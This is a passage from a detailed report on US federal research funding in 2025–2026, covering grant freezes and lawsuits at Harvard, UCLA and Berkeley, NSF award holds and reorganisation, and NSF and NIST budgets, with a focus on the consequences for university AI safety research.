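| Cornell | Over $1 billion | Alleged civil rights violations | About seven months | Settlement of $60 million |
| Northwestern | About $790 million | Alleged civil rights violations | Nearly eight months | Settlement of $75 million |
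| Pennsylvania | About $175 million | Policy on transgender athletes | Over three months | Settlement without a payment |
| Princeton | About $210 million | No full explanation | Varied by grant | Partial release without a public settlement |

These sums cover all fields, and no one has published the computing share for any of the eight universities. They also overstate a university's annual loss, because they include money for later years of multi-year grants. Harvard's $2.2 billion, for example, was more than three times the $686 million in federal research funding it received in fiscal year 2024 (Harvard Magazine, *What Research Is at Risk in Harvard’s Federal Funding Cuts?*).

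Either a settlement or a court order lets a university draw on a lab's grant again. The funding could still stop later if a higher court reverses the order or either side breaks the settlement.

### Harvard

On 11 April 2025 the government made Harvard's federal funding conditional on changes including new governance and hiring practices and audits of the viewpoints of faculty, students and staff. Harvard's president, Alan Garber, refused, and hours later the administration announced the freeze. In May agencies began terminating the grants, and by 5 June they had cancelled nearly 1,000 grants and contracts.

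Most of Harvard's federal money was for medical research, much of it from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The nearly 200 terminated NSF grants are the most likely to have included work on AI. In a single day, the government terminated three grants held by Vijay Janapa Reddi, an engineer who studies computing on small devices. He recalls in IEEE Spectrum's *How a Harvard Engineer Lost Three Grants in One Day* that his group was finishing submissions for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, when internal emails listing the cancelled grants went out at about 10 p.m.

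One of the three grants was for very cheap, low-power processors for uses such as detecting spoiled food, and another was for a community workshop. The third involved MLCommons, a non-profit organisation that sets shared tests, or benchmarks, for machine-learning systems. Janapa Reddi, its vice president, was helping to build open-source tools and benchmarks for foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) in science. As he describes it, the project was meant to make AI more useful to scientists, so it is not AI safety research even in the broad sense. But researchers also use benchmarks to test models for safety, and a freeze would have stopped a grant for safety benchmarks too.

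Harvard Magazine's sample of the cancelled awards includes one other NSF grant for AI research, $566,128 for deep-learning methods to search for useful drugs, which is not safety research either. No published list identifies an AI safety award among Harvard's terminated grants.

Harvard's SLES award is the obvious candidate for a terminated AI safety grant, and it probably still had more than a year to run in May 2025. If NSF ended Harvard's grants without regard to subject, there was about a 75% chance that it ended this one. That estimate is based only on the overall share of grants terminated, and NSF may have spared some kinds of award more than others.

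The end date in NSF's public search may not show whether NSF terminated the award. If NSF later restored the award, it may have restored the original end date too, even if funding had stopped for months. Grant Witness also tracks reinstated grants, so its records would be a better place to check.

Harvard's partners also lost money. When Harvard held the main award, the termination also ended subawards, the portions of a grant that a university passes on to other institutions. But a Harvard researcher with a subaward from another university could keep it unless the government had also cut off that university, according to The Harvard Crimson's *After a Semester of Catastrophic Federal Cuts*. A freeze at one university could therefore interrupt a joint AI project at another that the government hadn't targeted.

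Harvard used its own money to keep labs going. In May it set aside $250 million for research, on top of the roughly $500 million it normally spends each year. The new money equalled a little over four months of Harvard's federal research funding in fiscal year 2024. From July the Faculty of Arts and Sciences used its share to cover 80% of the operating expenses of terminated grants held by tenure-track professors. It also paid tuition and stipends for graduate students who had depended on those grants.

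This funding would have protected a doctoral student in machine learning fairly well for a while. It was less useful to a professor trying to keep a postdoctoral researcher who had other offers. Alberto Ascherio, a professor of public health, told The Harvard Crimson that labs needed at least a year's funding in hand to keep the best scientists, and that paying salaries from day to day was not enough.

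In early September 2025, Judge Allison Burroughs of the federal district court in Boston ruled that the cuts to Harvard's funding were unlawful because the government had violated the university's right to free speech and ignored procedures that federal law requires. She described the government's concern about antisemitism as largely "a smoke screen" for demands about Harvard's governance, staffing and admissions. Payments had resumed by November.

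Research did not recover immediately when funding was restored. A year after losing his funding, the Harvard computational biologist Sean Eddy was one of the last people left in his lab, which had once held more than a dozen researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026).

Harvard's federal research revenue fell by nearly 20% to $506 million in fiscal year 2026, as The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard’s Federal Research Revenue Fell 20 Percent in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) reports, and its federally sponsored research activity fell by about a third on a comparable basis. Revenue may have fallen less than activity because some of the year's payments covered work done before the ruling. Both figures cover all fields, and neither separates the effect of the freeze from that of a nationwide slowdown in new grants.

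In September 2026, Harvard announced another $150 million of its own money for research. Harvard Magazine's *When Government Funding Dropped, Harvard Found Partners* reports that the plans include large-scale computing and AI infrastructure. Most of the fund, $100 million, goes to Harvard's schools in proportion to their federal research spending. The fund also invites proposals in neuroscience, immunology, and energy and climate. AI safety isn't listed, but a safety group might benefit from the computing equipment or its school's share.

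### UCLA and the rest of the University of California

The University of California lost grants in two waves. In the first, grants were terminated mainly because of their topics. Lawyers for the researchers put the losses from January to June 2025 at more than $324 million, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*. The second wave was the $584 million freeze at UCLA, which had nothing to do with the subject of the research. The freeze made up nearly two-thirds of the combined total of about $908 million.

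Six researchers, including Neeta Thakur of the University of California, San Francisco, had already sued over the first wave of grant cancellations in a class action, Thakur v. Trump. On 23 June 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. She ordered NSF to restore 114 grants and barred it from cancelling others in the same way, as Piedmont Exedra's *Federal judge orders Trump administration to restore hundreds of UCLA research grants* reports.

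On 30 July NSF suspended about 300 grants at UCLA, worth $81 million. NIH and the Department of Energy suspended hundreds more. The administration accused UCLA of failing to provide a research environment free of antisemitism and of discriminating against white and Asian American applicants. It wanted $1 billion and extensive campus changes in return for restoring the grants.

NSF argued that Lin's June order didn't apply because it covered terminations, and these were suspensions. Lin rejected that argument in an order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on 12 August. She wrote that NSF's choice of word was "a distinction without a difference in this case", according to Higher Ed Dive, and explained that her ban on terminations covered any long-term or indefinite loss of funding. She also found that NSF had used a form letter without giving a reason specific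 to each grant, and had not properly considered how much researchers relied on the money. NSF said the next day that it had reinstated the grants.

The UCLA part of the UCLA–Illinois SLES project may well have been among the 300. These accounts don't include UCLA's total number of active NSF grants, so there is no figure comparable to Harvard's 75%. If NSF suspended the award, the interruption lasted about two weeks. Work at Illinois could have continued if each university had its own award, but it would probably have stopped too if Illinois was funded through a subaward from UCLA.

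Even a two-week suspension could do lasting damage. One UCLA professor told the court that the suspension had stalled research and led a prospective graduate student to join another project. The suspension also had no end date, so a professor deciding in early August whether to hire someone for the autumn couldn't assume that a judge would intervene within days.

Most of the frozen money at UCLA came from agencies other than NSF, and those grants took longer to restore. On 22 September, Lin ordered the government to restore more than $500 million, according to JURIST's *US federal judge blocks Trump administration’s grant suspensions* (2025). The agencies eventually restored almost all of the roughly $900 million from both waves, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026).

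### Which court can restore a grant?

The government's main defence in these cases is that researchers and universities should have sued in the Court of Federal Claims, not a federal district court. A district court can order an agency to reverse an unlawful decision, which lets the lab start spending again. The Court of Federal Claims hears claims for money the government owes, including under contracts. A win there usually brings compensation, which may arrive long after the lab has lost its staff. A professor may also have trouble suing there, because the agency's agreement is with the university.

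In August 2025 the Supreme Court strengthened the government's position with an order in a case about NIH grants. As in a similar order on education grants that spring, the Court said that claims over cancelled grants must go to the Court of Federal Claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court turns down Trump’s plan to cut off UC research grants* (2026). The order came after Lin had restored UCLA's NSF grants and before Burroughs ruled for Harvard. It did not end either case, because the plaintiffs were also arguing that the government had violated their constitutional rights.

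In May 2026 the 9th Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, limited the Thakur case to the claim under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and ruled 3–0 for the researchers. The judges accepted that the government may choose which programmes to fund, but found that the agencies had probably violated the Constitution by ending individual grants within existing programmes because of the viewpoints the researchers seemed to hold.

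The administration asked the Supreme Court to overturn that ruling. Its lawyers argued that a government paying for speech may promote the views it favours, as Mint's *Trump Rejected by Supreme Court in Bid to End ‘DEI’ Grants* reports. This argument has some merit, since any funding agency prefers some ideas to others, and a broad rule against doing so would be unworkable. The 9th Circuit's distinction partly answers it, because it still lets the government close a whole programme.

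On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal, without giving reasons. The restored NSF and humanities grants at issue, which had about $59 million left to spend, therefore remain in force. A separate settlement had already resolved the dispute over Environmental Protection Agency grants.

The Supreme Court's refusal does not bind courts elsewhere. But Claudia Polsky, a lawyer for the researchers, told Jefferson Public Radio that she expects other judges to find the 9th Circuit's ruling persuasive. The injunction covers only University of California researchers, so it does not directly help Casey Fiesler in Colorado, who lost a grant on AI literacy, or the team in Rochester that lost one on deepfake detection.

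A researcher whose grant mentioned misinformation can plausibly say that officials were punishing a viewpoint. That claim is much harder to make for a technical AI safety project, such as proving that a language model will obey a constraint, because it's difficult to say what viewpoint the government wanted to suppress. This doesn't matter much at Harvard, where the protected speech was the university's own refusal of the government's demands and the retaliation affected every grant. It may matter a good deal at UCLA. Lin restored the NSF grants there mainly because of the form letters and missing reasons, and the 9th Circuit has since removed such procedural claims from the case. No report has emerged of NSF stopping the UCLA grants again, but a future freeze might be harder to challenge on those grounds.

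Harvard's victory is less secure than the one in Thakur. On 5 October 2026 the government asked the 1st Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, to set aside the order restoring Harvard's funding. The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) reports that nearly $2.7 billion is at stake. The government's lawyer, Michael Velchik, said that any right to the money came from contracts, so Harvard should have sued in the Court of Federal Claims.

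Harvard's lawyer, Paul Clement, replied that the case was about retaliation and discrimination. According to Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts*, he also pointed out that the government accepted the district court's power to review the letters that froze the money and disputed only its power to review the later termination letters. If the judges accept the government's distinction, an agency could avoid district court review of frozen grants by terminating them.

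Judge Sandra Lynch criticised the administration for acting without an investigation. KSAT's *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts* (2026) reports that Judge Joshua Dunlap asked Clement whether Burroughs had in effect ordered a payment. The panel did not rule that day, and no decision was known as of mid-November.

Another case may protect researchers who can't show that the government punished a viewpoint. A Massachusetts federal judge has ruled that the administration cannot terminate already awarded grants solely because of the president's current priorities. She refused to suspend that judgment on 3 November 2026 (Manganis, 2026, *Mass. Judge Nixes Feds' Bid To Stay Grant Termination Ruling*). NSF gave changed priorities as the reason for its April 2025 terminations. If the ruling survives and applies to NSF grants, it would protect technical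 projects as well as politically sensitive ones.

The courts have also blocked a measure that would have affected every university with federal grants. In 2025 the administration tried to cap payments for indirect costs at 15% of direct costs, first at NIH and then at NSF and the departments of Energy and Defense. According to Higher Ed Dive's *NIH cap on indirect research costs struck down on appeal*, the 1st Circuit rejected the NIH cap in January 2026, and district judges had already blocked the others. For the imaginary $800,000 grant, with $533,000 in direct costs, a 15% cap would have cut the payment for indirect costs from about $267,000 to $80,000.

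### Berkeley's suspended grants

NSF gave a different justification when it suspended 18 grants worth nearly $21 million at the University of California, Berkeley, in a letter dated 13 April 2026. It accused the lead researchers of failing to disclose foreign funding. Newsday reports that most of the countries NSF named were American allies, such as the United Kingdom, Australia and Switzerland, and only one suspension mentioned China.

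Federal rules allow researchers to receive foreign money but require applicants to disclose their other funding. NSF has a good reason to enforce this, because undisclosed support can hide a conflict of interest or pay twice for the same work. NSF has not published its evidence in these cases, and several of the researchers say they never received the money. Markita Landry, a chemist who was about two-thirds of the way through a $600,000 grant on editing plant genes, said she had no financial or academic tie to Britain that she knew of. NSF also told Berkeley that it would not let the university correct the alleged failings.

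The 18 grants ranged from a study of the skin colour of poison frogs to AI research on autonomous driving. The driving project is the only one that press accounts describe as AI research. It would count as AI safety in the broad sense if it dealt with how reliably the software works in unfamiliar conditions, but not if it only aimed to make cars drive faster or more efficiently. The project's title and abstract could settle the question, and Grant Witness lists all 18 grants. Berkeley also took part in two of the first SLES projects, but it is unclear from published accounts whether either was among the 18.

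Another suspended grant paid to train doctoral students in using data to study disparities in the criminal justice system. That is close to fairness research, although the short description doesn't mention AI. In 2025, NSF had cancelled this grant and one for museum exhibits designed with Indigenous young people, then restored both after Lin's June order.

Ross, who co-founded Grant Witness, thinks NSF was looking for a new way to act against Berkeley or the wider university, whose researchers had beaten it in court. The mixture of subjects and the renewed suspension of two grants that a judge had already restored fit that explanation, but they would also fit a careless check of disclosure records. Polsky was concerned that suspending the museum grant might breach Lin's order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration again suspends UC Berkeley research grants* (2026). No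 ruling on that question has come to light, nor has any report that NSF lifted the suspensions.

Berkeley probably lost well under $21 million, because many of the researchers had already spent most of their grant money. The suspensions may still have affected labs that kept their grants. Landry said colleagues were nervous about applying for new funding because they weren't sure what they had to disclose. AI safety researchers could have the same worry if they receive gifts from foreign foundations, as Stuart Russell did from Britain's Leverhulme Trust.

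### Holds on new awards

NSF also stopped nearly all new awards to Duke, Harvard, Princeton and Yale, including awards for proposals that outside experts had recommended and NSF's own managers had approved. On 9 April 2026 its Office of Award Management, which finalises grants, marked the four universities in an internal database with the words "Future Awards to Organization on Hold". Researchers could still draw on their existing grants.

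Nature's reporters obtained an internal list of 33 stalled proposals from researchers at the four universities and their collaborators. The proposals had waited an average of 91 days, many since before the formal hold, although the office normally finalised a research grant in about ten days. The four universities had together received 13 new grants so far that fiscal year, compared with 218 in 2024. The hold explains only part of that drop, because NSF was making fewer awards everywhere.

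NSF gave no reason for the hold, and the White House denied that the administration was taking action against the four universities. NSF staff told Nature that the agency normally used this kind of hold only in extreme situations, such as when a university closes or fails an audit. Legal scholars thought the hold might violate Burroughs's ruling, which permanently bars federal agencies from repeating their action against Harvard.

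Nature published its story on 27 May. The next day NSF removed the note for Duke, Harvard and Yale, and staff said the agency had released a few grants to Harvard and Duke. The update doesn't mention Princeton. The timing suggests that publicity contributed to the change, although NSF may already have been planning it.

A hold would not have stopped an active SLES award at Harvard or Princeton, because NSF planned to commit the full sum for each project at the start. Continuing grants, which are paid in instalments, were at greater risk. A Yale-led programme on predicting pandemics was still waiting for an instalment of more than $2 million that a programme officer had approved in January, and many of its 40 staff had left.

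For an AI safety group, the greater danger was to its next grant. A team whose SLES award was due to end in 2026 or 2027 needed new funding around the time of the hold. About 85% of the stalled proposals were in mathematics, the physical sciences and engineering, which again shows that the subject mattered little. Several were in quantum information science, a field the administration says it wants to prioritise. Nature did not publish the list or a figure for computing, so there is no way to tell whether any of the proposals were on AI safety. None of the researchers Nature contacted had known about the hold, and some AI safety researchers may also have mistaken a deliberate block for an ordinary delay.

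## What was proposed for the NSF and NIST budgets, and what happened to the money?

AI safety groups that kept their existing grants still needed new ones, and their chances depended on how much money NSF had and how much of it NSF awarded. In two consecutive years, President Trump asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by more than half. Congress rejected the first request and had not decided on the second by early December 2026. Despite the rejection, NSF made only about 6,200 new awards in fiscal year (FY) 2026, compared with an average of about 11,380 a year from FY 2021 to FY 2024.

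Those counts cover all of science and don't separate out AI safety. Computing and AI as a whole seem to have done better than most subjects, judging by their figures. NIST gives universities much less money than NSF does, but it involves them in its work on testing and standards.

### Requests, appropriations and awards

NIST spends most of its money in its own laboratories, so its row in the table shows only what Congress provided.

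| | FY 2024 | FY 2025 | FY 2026 | FY 2027, as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF: President's request | $11.3 billion | $10.2 billion | $3.90 billion | $3.96 billion |
| NSF: appropriation | $9.06 billion | $9.06 billion | $8.75 billion | None yet. House bill $7.0 billion, Senate draft about $8.83 billion |
| NSF: new awards | About 11,380 (yearly average, FY 2021–24) | About 8,650 | About 6,200 by 17 September | Year has just begun |
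| NIST: appropriation | $1.46 billion | About $1.16 billion | $1.85 billion | None yet. House bill about $1.0 billion, apparently on a narrower basis |

Most of the NSF budget figures up to FY 2026 come from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026), a briefing for Congress. COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) has the final sum for FY 2026 and the House bill for FY 2027. The Senate figure comes from *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, which the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group, published in November 2026. The award counts come from Grant Witness, as reported by AAU, an association of research universities, and by Quinn (2026) in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*.

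Congress labelled $234 million of NSF's FY 2025 appropriation, meant for large research facilities, as emergency spending, and the President then cancelled it. That left NSF with about $8.83 billion to use that year. Its FY 2026 appropriation was about 1% below that amount.

### What the FY 2026 request would have done to computing and AI

On 30 May 2025 the administration asked Congress for $3.9 billion for NSF, a 56.9% cut. According to WBHM's *Scientists reel as turmoil roils National Science Foundation*, the White House said it was cutting climate, clean energy, "woke" social science and low-priority areas, while keeping funding for AI and quantum research at current levels.

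The request would have cut the budget of NSF's computing directorate, CISE, by 65%, from $989 million in FY 2024 to $346 million, but raised NSF's AI spending by 3.1%, from about $636 million to $655 million. This was possible because NSF counts AI spending across all its directorates. Even if CISE had spent its whole reduced budget on AI, other parts of NSF would have had to supply at least $309 million of the AI total. AI's share of NSF's budget would have risen from 7% to about 17%.

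This would have affected AI safety researchers differently depending on how NSF classified their work. A group studying why language models invent facts could have applied for money from the protected AI total. The control theorists and formal methods researchers in the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) programme often also depend on general computing and engineering programmes, and the engineering directorate would have lost 75% of its budget. The published AI total also has no separate amount for safety, so NSF could have met its AI target while cutting its spending on safety.

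Congress did not agree to these cuts. The Senate committee proposed $9.0 billion for NSF in July 2025, and the House committee proposed $7.0 billion in September. Neither committee's bill set a figure for CISE. A 43-day government shutdown delayed the final decision, and a temporary law then kept the government open until 30 January 2026, according to COSSA's *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). A compromise bill passed the House by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. It gave NSF $8.75 billion, which was much closer to the Senate committee's figure than to the House committee's.

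Most of the reduction fell on STEM education, which went from nearly $1.2 billion to $938 million. NSF's main research account received $7,176.5 million, the same as in FY 2024. In January, FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reported that Senate Democrats had predicted in a summary that the budget would support 10,000 new awards. NSF made fewer than two-thirds of that number.

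### Why awards fell while the appropriation held

Part of the explanation is a change in how NSF pays for grants. It used to pay many in yearly instalments. NSF has now barred staff from doing this in most cases, according to *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese summary of Nature's reporting. NSF pays new grants in full at the start and has also been paying off the remaining instalments on older ones.

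Paying new grants in full up front reduces the number of new awards. For example, a hypothetical NSF programme has $30 million a year and makes three-year grants of $900,000, paid in annual instalments of $300,000. In a normal year it pays 100 instalments, about a third of them to new grants, so it makes about 33 new awards. If NSF tells it to pay new grants in full, about $20 million still goes to instalments on older grants, and the remaining $10 million covers only 11 new awards. If the programme also pays off everything it owes on the older grants, it has no money left for new ones that year.

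This shortage ends once the programme has paid off its older grants, and $30 million again funds 33 grants a year. The labs that win them also have more secure funding than before, because NSF can no longer withhold a later instalment, although it can still terminate the grant. The actual effect on NSF was smaller than in the example because it already paid many grants, such as those in SLES, in full at the start.

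Up-front payment probably explains much of the fall in awards in FY 2025. NSF had committed $8.1 billion, most of its budget, by mid-September 2025, yet it finished the year with about 24% fewer awards than the earlier average. Up-front payment explains less of the further fall in FY 2026, when much of the money went unspent. Quinn reports that NSF had committed only $6.3 billion by mid-September 2026, 22% less than at the same point a year before. Awards had fallen by 28%, from 8,600 to 6,200. If they had also fallen by 22%, there would have been about 6,700. The comparison is crude because the totals include facilities and payments on older grants, but it suggests that unspent money accounted for most of the second year's drop.

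Nature traced the shortage mainly to $1 billion that NSF had placed in a central account, where its ordinary grant programmes couldn't use it. An anonymous NSF employee said most of it was for a project called Grand Research Challenges, meant to support fields such as advanced materials and AI. The American Institute of Physics describes the White House as withholding the money. By October the New York Times had reported a higher figure, $1.4 billion, or about a fifth of NSF's main research budget, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). The two sums probably overlap.

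NSF can still spend this money. It has two years to use each appropriation, so what remains from FY 2026 is available until September 2027. In Physics Today's *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences*, Kei Koizumi of the Union of Concerned Scientists says that NSF has traditionally committed its money within the first year. A delay can do much of the same damage as a cut. For example, a lab whose grant ends in summer 2026 can't pay a postdoctoral researcher that autumn with an award that arrives a year later.

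NSF also had fewer people to process grants and less time to do it. It has lost about a third of its staff since January 2025, according to Widder's *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026). In January 2026 its chief management officer said that the cuts had left the agency short of employees and that it was seeking permission to hire, according to Kean University's *Important Funding Agency Updates*. Its full-year budget arrived nearly four months into the fiscal year. An August 2025 executive order also directed agencies to have senior political appointees review new awards. It is unclear how many NSF awards this review has delayed or stopped.

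Staff shortages and a late budget would probably slow awards in every subject. They don't explain why NSF set aside $1 billion, or why, as Mervis reported, it cut the budgets of programmes that already had recommended proposals waiting.

### X-Labs and the money moved between directorates

On 14 May 2026 NSF announced X-Labs, a plan to spend $1.5 billion over ten years on independent, full-time teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs. R&D World's *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund generational breakthrough* explains that NSF will pay the teams as they reach agreed milestones, using contracts called Other Transactions Agreements, which avoid the usual grant procedures. The first topics are quantum systems and new scientific instruments, some of which would use AI.

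A month later, Mervis reported in *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say* that NSF was cutting hundreds of its core research programmes by 20% to 30% or more, although its total budget had fallen by only 3%. Unnamed sources suspected that the aim was to free money for X-Labs. NSF had given no public explanation. Programme officers were told in one internal memo to withdraw recommendations awaiting approval and not to tell the applicants.

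The budget figures only partly support the sources' suspicion. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, compares NSF's spending plan for FY 2026 with its budget for FY 2024. The Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP), which runs X-Labs, grew by $283 million, or 46%. The six traditional research directorates, including CISE, lost a combined $860 million. TIP's growth accounts for about a third of that loss, and most of the rest went to cross-directorate activities, support services and polar research. X-Labs would cost $150 million a year if NSF spread the money evenly, far less than the directorates lost.

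Joel Widder has spent much of his career arguing for larger NSF budgets, and his essay criticizes TIP. But he acknowledges that TIP doesn't explain most of the shift, and his FY 2024 figures match those of the Congressional Research Service.

His comparison also allows a rough estimate of the cut to computing (CISE). The social sciences lost 40%, biology 27%, geosciences 22% and engineering 17%. Those cuts total about $680 million when applied to FY 2024 budgets, counting geosciences outside the polar programme at about $1 billion. That leaves roughly $180 million of losses for CISE and for mathematics and physical sciences together. Widder says that all six lost more than 5%. CISE's cut was therefore probably between 5% and 10%, or about $50 million to $100 million.

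That is a much smaller cut than the 65% in the President's request, and smaller than those in most other directorates, but it doesn't show how many computing grants NSF made. New awards fell in every part of NSF, according to 文, who gives a separate count only for the social sciences directorate. It had made 84 new awards by August, about 11% of its usual number, mostly in AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making. Sociology, economics and political science had received none. A connection to AI therefore seems to have helped even where NSF was making very few grants. An AI safety researcher may have benefited from this preference, though a project that applies AI to economics would fit it just as well as one that makes AI safer.

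X-Labs is a poor fit for most university safety groups. NSF plans to pay each team $10 million to $50 million a year, so one year of the smallest X-Lab would cost almost as much as the whole first round of SLES. Teams are also meant to work full time on a single problem with clear milestones. A professor with four doctoral students and a teaching load would struggle to compete, unless the university set up a separate organisation. An alignment group might also find milestones hard to write, because researchers don't yet agree on how to measure progress on alignment.

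### Who controls NSF's money?

Congress tried to limit transfers of this kind. In the report accompanying the FY 2026 law, it said that no NSF directorate should fall more than 5% below its FY 2024 level. Eos' *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets by up to 30%* quotes a complaint that the agency appeared to be defying that instruction. Agencies usually follow such instructions, but the instructions generally don't have the force of law. NSF therefore has some legal room to depart from the 5% limit, and Congress can do little about it except write a stricter law the next year.

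On 24 April 2026 Trump dismissed the entire National Science Board, which Congress created in 1950 to oversee NSF, approve its largest awards and advise the government on science. He had named no replacements by May, according to CC Daily's *Washington Watch* (2026), and the seats were still empty in September. NSF had only an acting director for at least sixteen months after Panchanathan resigned in April 2025.

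NSF has also reorganised its staff. It replaced its 37 divisions, most of them built around a discipline, with sections. Researchers on temporary loan from universities can no longer hold supervisory posts. These changes may let NSF move money to a new priority faster, but they could also leave fewer people in charge who know a specialised field well. That matters for AI safety because the field is small and its methods range from philosophy to control theory.

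### The FY 2027 request

On 3 April 2026 the administration asked for $3.96 billion for NSF, 55% less than Congress had just provided. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists AI and quantum information science as its two "Frontier Initiatives". The request would close the social sciences directorate and, according to Widder, cut even TIP by 43%.

Widder also reports that the request would lower the share of proposals that NSF funds from 19% to 7%. A researcher would then need to submit about 14 proposals on average to win one grant, up from about five, so a small group could spend much of its year writing proposals that fail.

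APS News (2026) reports that the administration wants to use $1.2 billion from an existing infrastructure law for a new Office of AI and Quantum at the Department of Energy. The money would pay for supercomputers at two national laboratories. The office would coordinate work for the Genesis Mission, a White House programme to use AI in scientific research. Universities may get time on the supercomputers, but that wouldn't fund doctoral students' salaries.

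The House committee approved $7.0 billion for NSF in May 2026. The vote was 32 to 28, according to the University of Washington's *CJS Bill Clears House Appropriations Committee*. The Senate committee did not publish its draft until 12 November. That draft would give NSF a modest increase, while the House bill would cut its budget by 20%, according to *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026). A temporary law funds agencies until 11 December, and the two chambers were still negotiating as that deadline approached. If they compromise in the same way as they did for FY 2026, NSF would get about $8.6 billion.

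The text accompanying the budget figures may matter more than the figures. The Senate's report rejects closing the social sciences directorate, criticizes the administration for ignoring the earlier limit on cuts to directorates, and requires NSF to publish funding calls on time. It would also keep universities' indirect-cost rates at their FY 2024 level. The House bill leaves NSF much more freedom. Neither a higher total nor a reporting requirement would force NSF to make a given number of awards, so FY 2027 could repeat FY 2026 even if the Senate's version prevails.

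Congress is also deciding how much power political appointees should have over grants. The White House budget office has proposed a rule that would change how agencies award grants. Kovac reports in *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process* that the House voted to pause the rule. The Senate's full-year bills don't pause it, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation, although the limit on indirect-cost rates would weaken one part of it.

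### The case for moving the money

The administration argues that NSF spreads its money too evenly. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, wants a "portfolio" that combines quick exploratory grants with longer support. In August 2026 NSF announced a dozen calls on this model, worth $1.5 billion in all, and said it would match the type and length of funding to the research instead of treating every question alike. FedScoop's *NSF offers $1.5 billion in foundational research funding* reports that the calls include computing systems and that NSF describes them as shorter and easier to follow. The calls depend on future appropriations, so they don't show that NSF has released the money it held back in FY 2026.

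This argument has some merit for AI safety in particular. An $800,000 grant over three years pays for a few people and very little computing, and some experiments on advanced models cost far more. A larger, longer award could let a university group train its own models instead of studying whatever companies release. A grant awarded quickly could also help researchers respond to a new model before it is out of date.

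The administration also wants companies to pay for more research. At a White House summit in October 2026, Trump spoke of a "golden age" of science and announced private investment in AI research and $100 million to help US citizens earn doctorates in science and technology. Nadworny (2026), in *After his university cutbacks, Trump announces $100 million for STEM researchers*, describes this as a shift from federal to private funding. Noam Ross of Grant Witness compared it to planting a tree where someone had "just burned down a forest". By Nadworny's figures, the administration had cancelled or paused more than $11 billion in research money to universities in two years, over a hundred times the amount of the new programme. Courts or settlements have since restored some of that money, so the comparison exaggerates the lasting loss.

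Private funding is a weaker substitute for public funding in AI safety than in fields such as chip design. Companies study the safety of their own models, but they have less reason to pay outsiders to look for faults in those models, or to study risks that would mostly harm other people. The researchers at the 2025 SLES workshop made a similar argument for public funding.

Other critics object to how the administration moved the money. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, asked NSF whether it intended to spend the $1.4 billion and whether the White House had given it instructions. UA.News' *Lofgren questions NSF over $1.4 billion in research funds* reports that she thinks NSF may have violated Congress's power over spending. Mike England, an NSF spokesman, said the agency had moved the funds to invest in its priorities, in line with the administration's. Neal Lane,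 who ran NSF under President Clinton, told Nature that withholding so much of the agency's budget in one year was unprecedented.

Lofgren's main complaint is about who decides how NSF's budget is divided. Congress divided it with a limit on how far any directorate's funding could fall, and NSF then divided it differently without saying so publicly. NSF can reasonably answer that it is still allowed to spend the money and that its new priorities include AI, which Congress also wants to support, but this doesn't address her complaint.

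It is also unclear how far the White House influences individual grants. Kratsios told Congress in July 2026 that the White House is not involved in deciding which proposals NSF funds. Documents later obtained by the group Democracy Forward include a May 2025 message in which a DOGE official at NSF said the White House had just sent him a list of misinformation grants to terminate. The White House replied that Kratsios had been speaking only for his own office, according to FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations*.

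### What universities get from NIST

NIST supports university work on AI in three main ways. It helps fund joint institutes such as TRAILS, the trustworthy AI institute that NSF and NIST set up in 2023 with $20 million over five years. It awards grants and cooperative agreements for measurement science, which can pay university researchers to develop ways of testing a technology or to work in NIST's laboratories. It also invites universities to join its AI safety consortium, which started in February 2024 with more than 200 members, most of them companies, universities and non-profit organisations.

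The consortium gives universities a say in how the government tests AI, but it doesn't pay them. Members sign a cooperative research agreement, and federal law lets an agency contribute staff, equipment and facilities to such an agreement, but not money. A university that left the consortium would lose contacts and influence but no research funding, whereas people would lose their jobs if it lost a measurement-science grant or its share of TRAILS.

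In its May 2025 budget outline, the White House proposed cutting NIST's budget by $325 million, or about 28%. Congress again rejected the cut. The House bill for FY 2026 would have raised NIST's budget by $122.8 million, according to Axios' *House GOP releases Commerce, Justice, Science bill* (2025), and the final package gave the agency $1.847 billion, according to Eos' *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (2026).

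The $1.847 billion is about 60% more than in FY 2025, but funding for NIST's own research probably did not rise that much. Zhang (2026), in *Multiple science agencies escape Trump’s proposed cuts*, calls the increase slight. The most likely explanation is that the $1.847 billion includes construction and earmarks (projects that members of Congress assign to a named recipient), while Zhang excludes them. The same difference would explain why Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026) describes a House proposal of around $1 billion for FY 2027 as a cut of only $160 million. An earmark for a university building doesn't fund AI safety research, so the smaller figures are the better guide.

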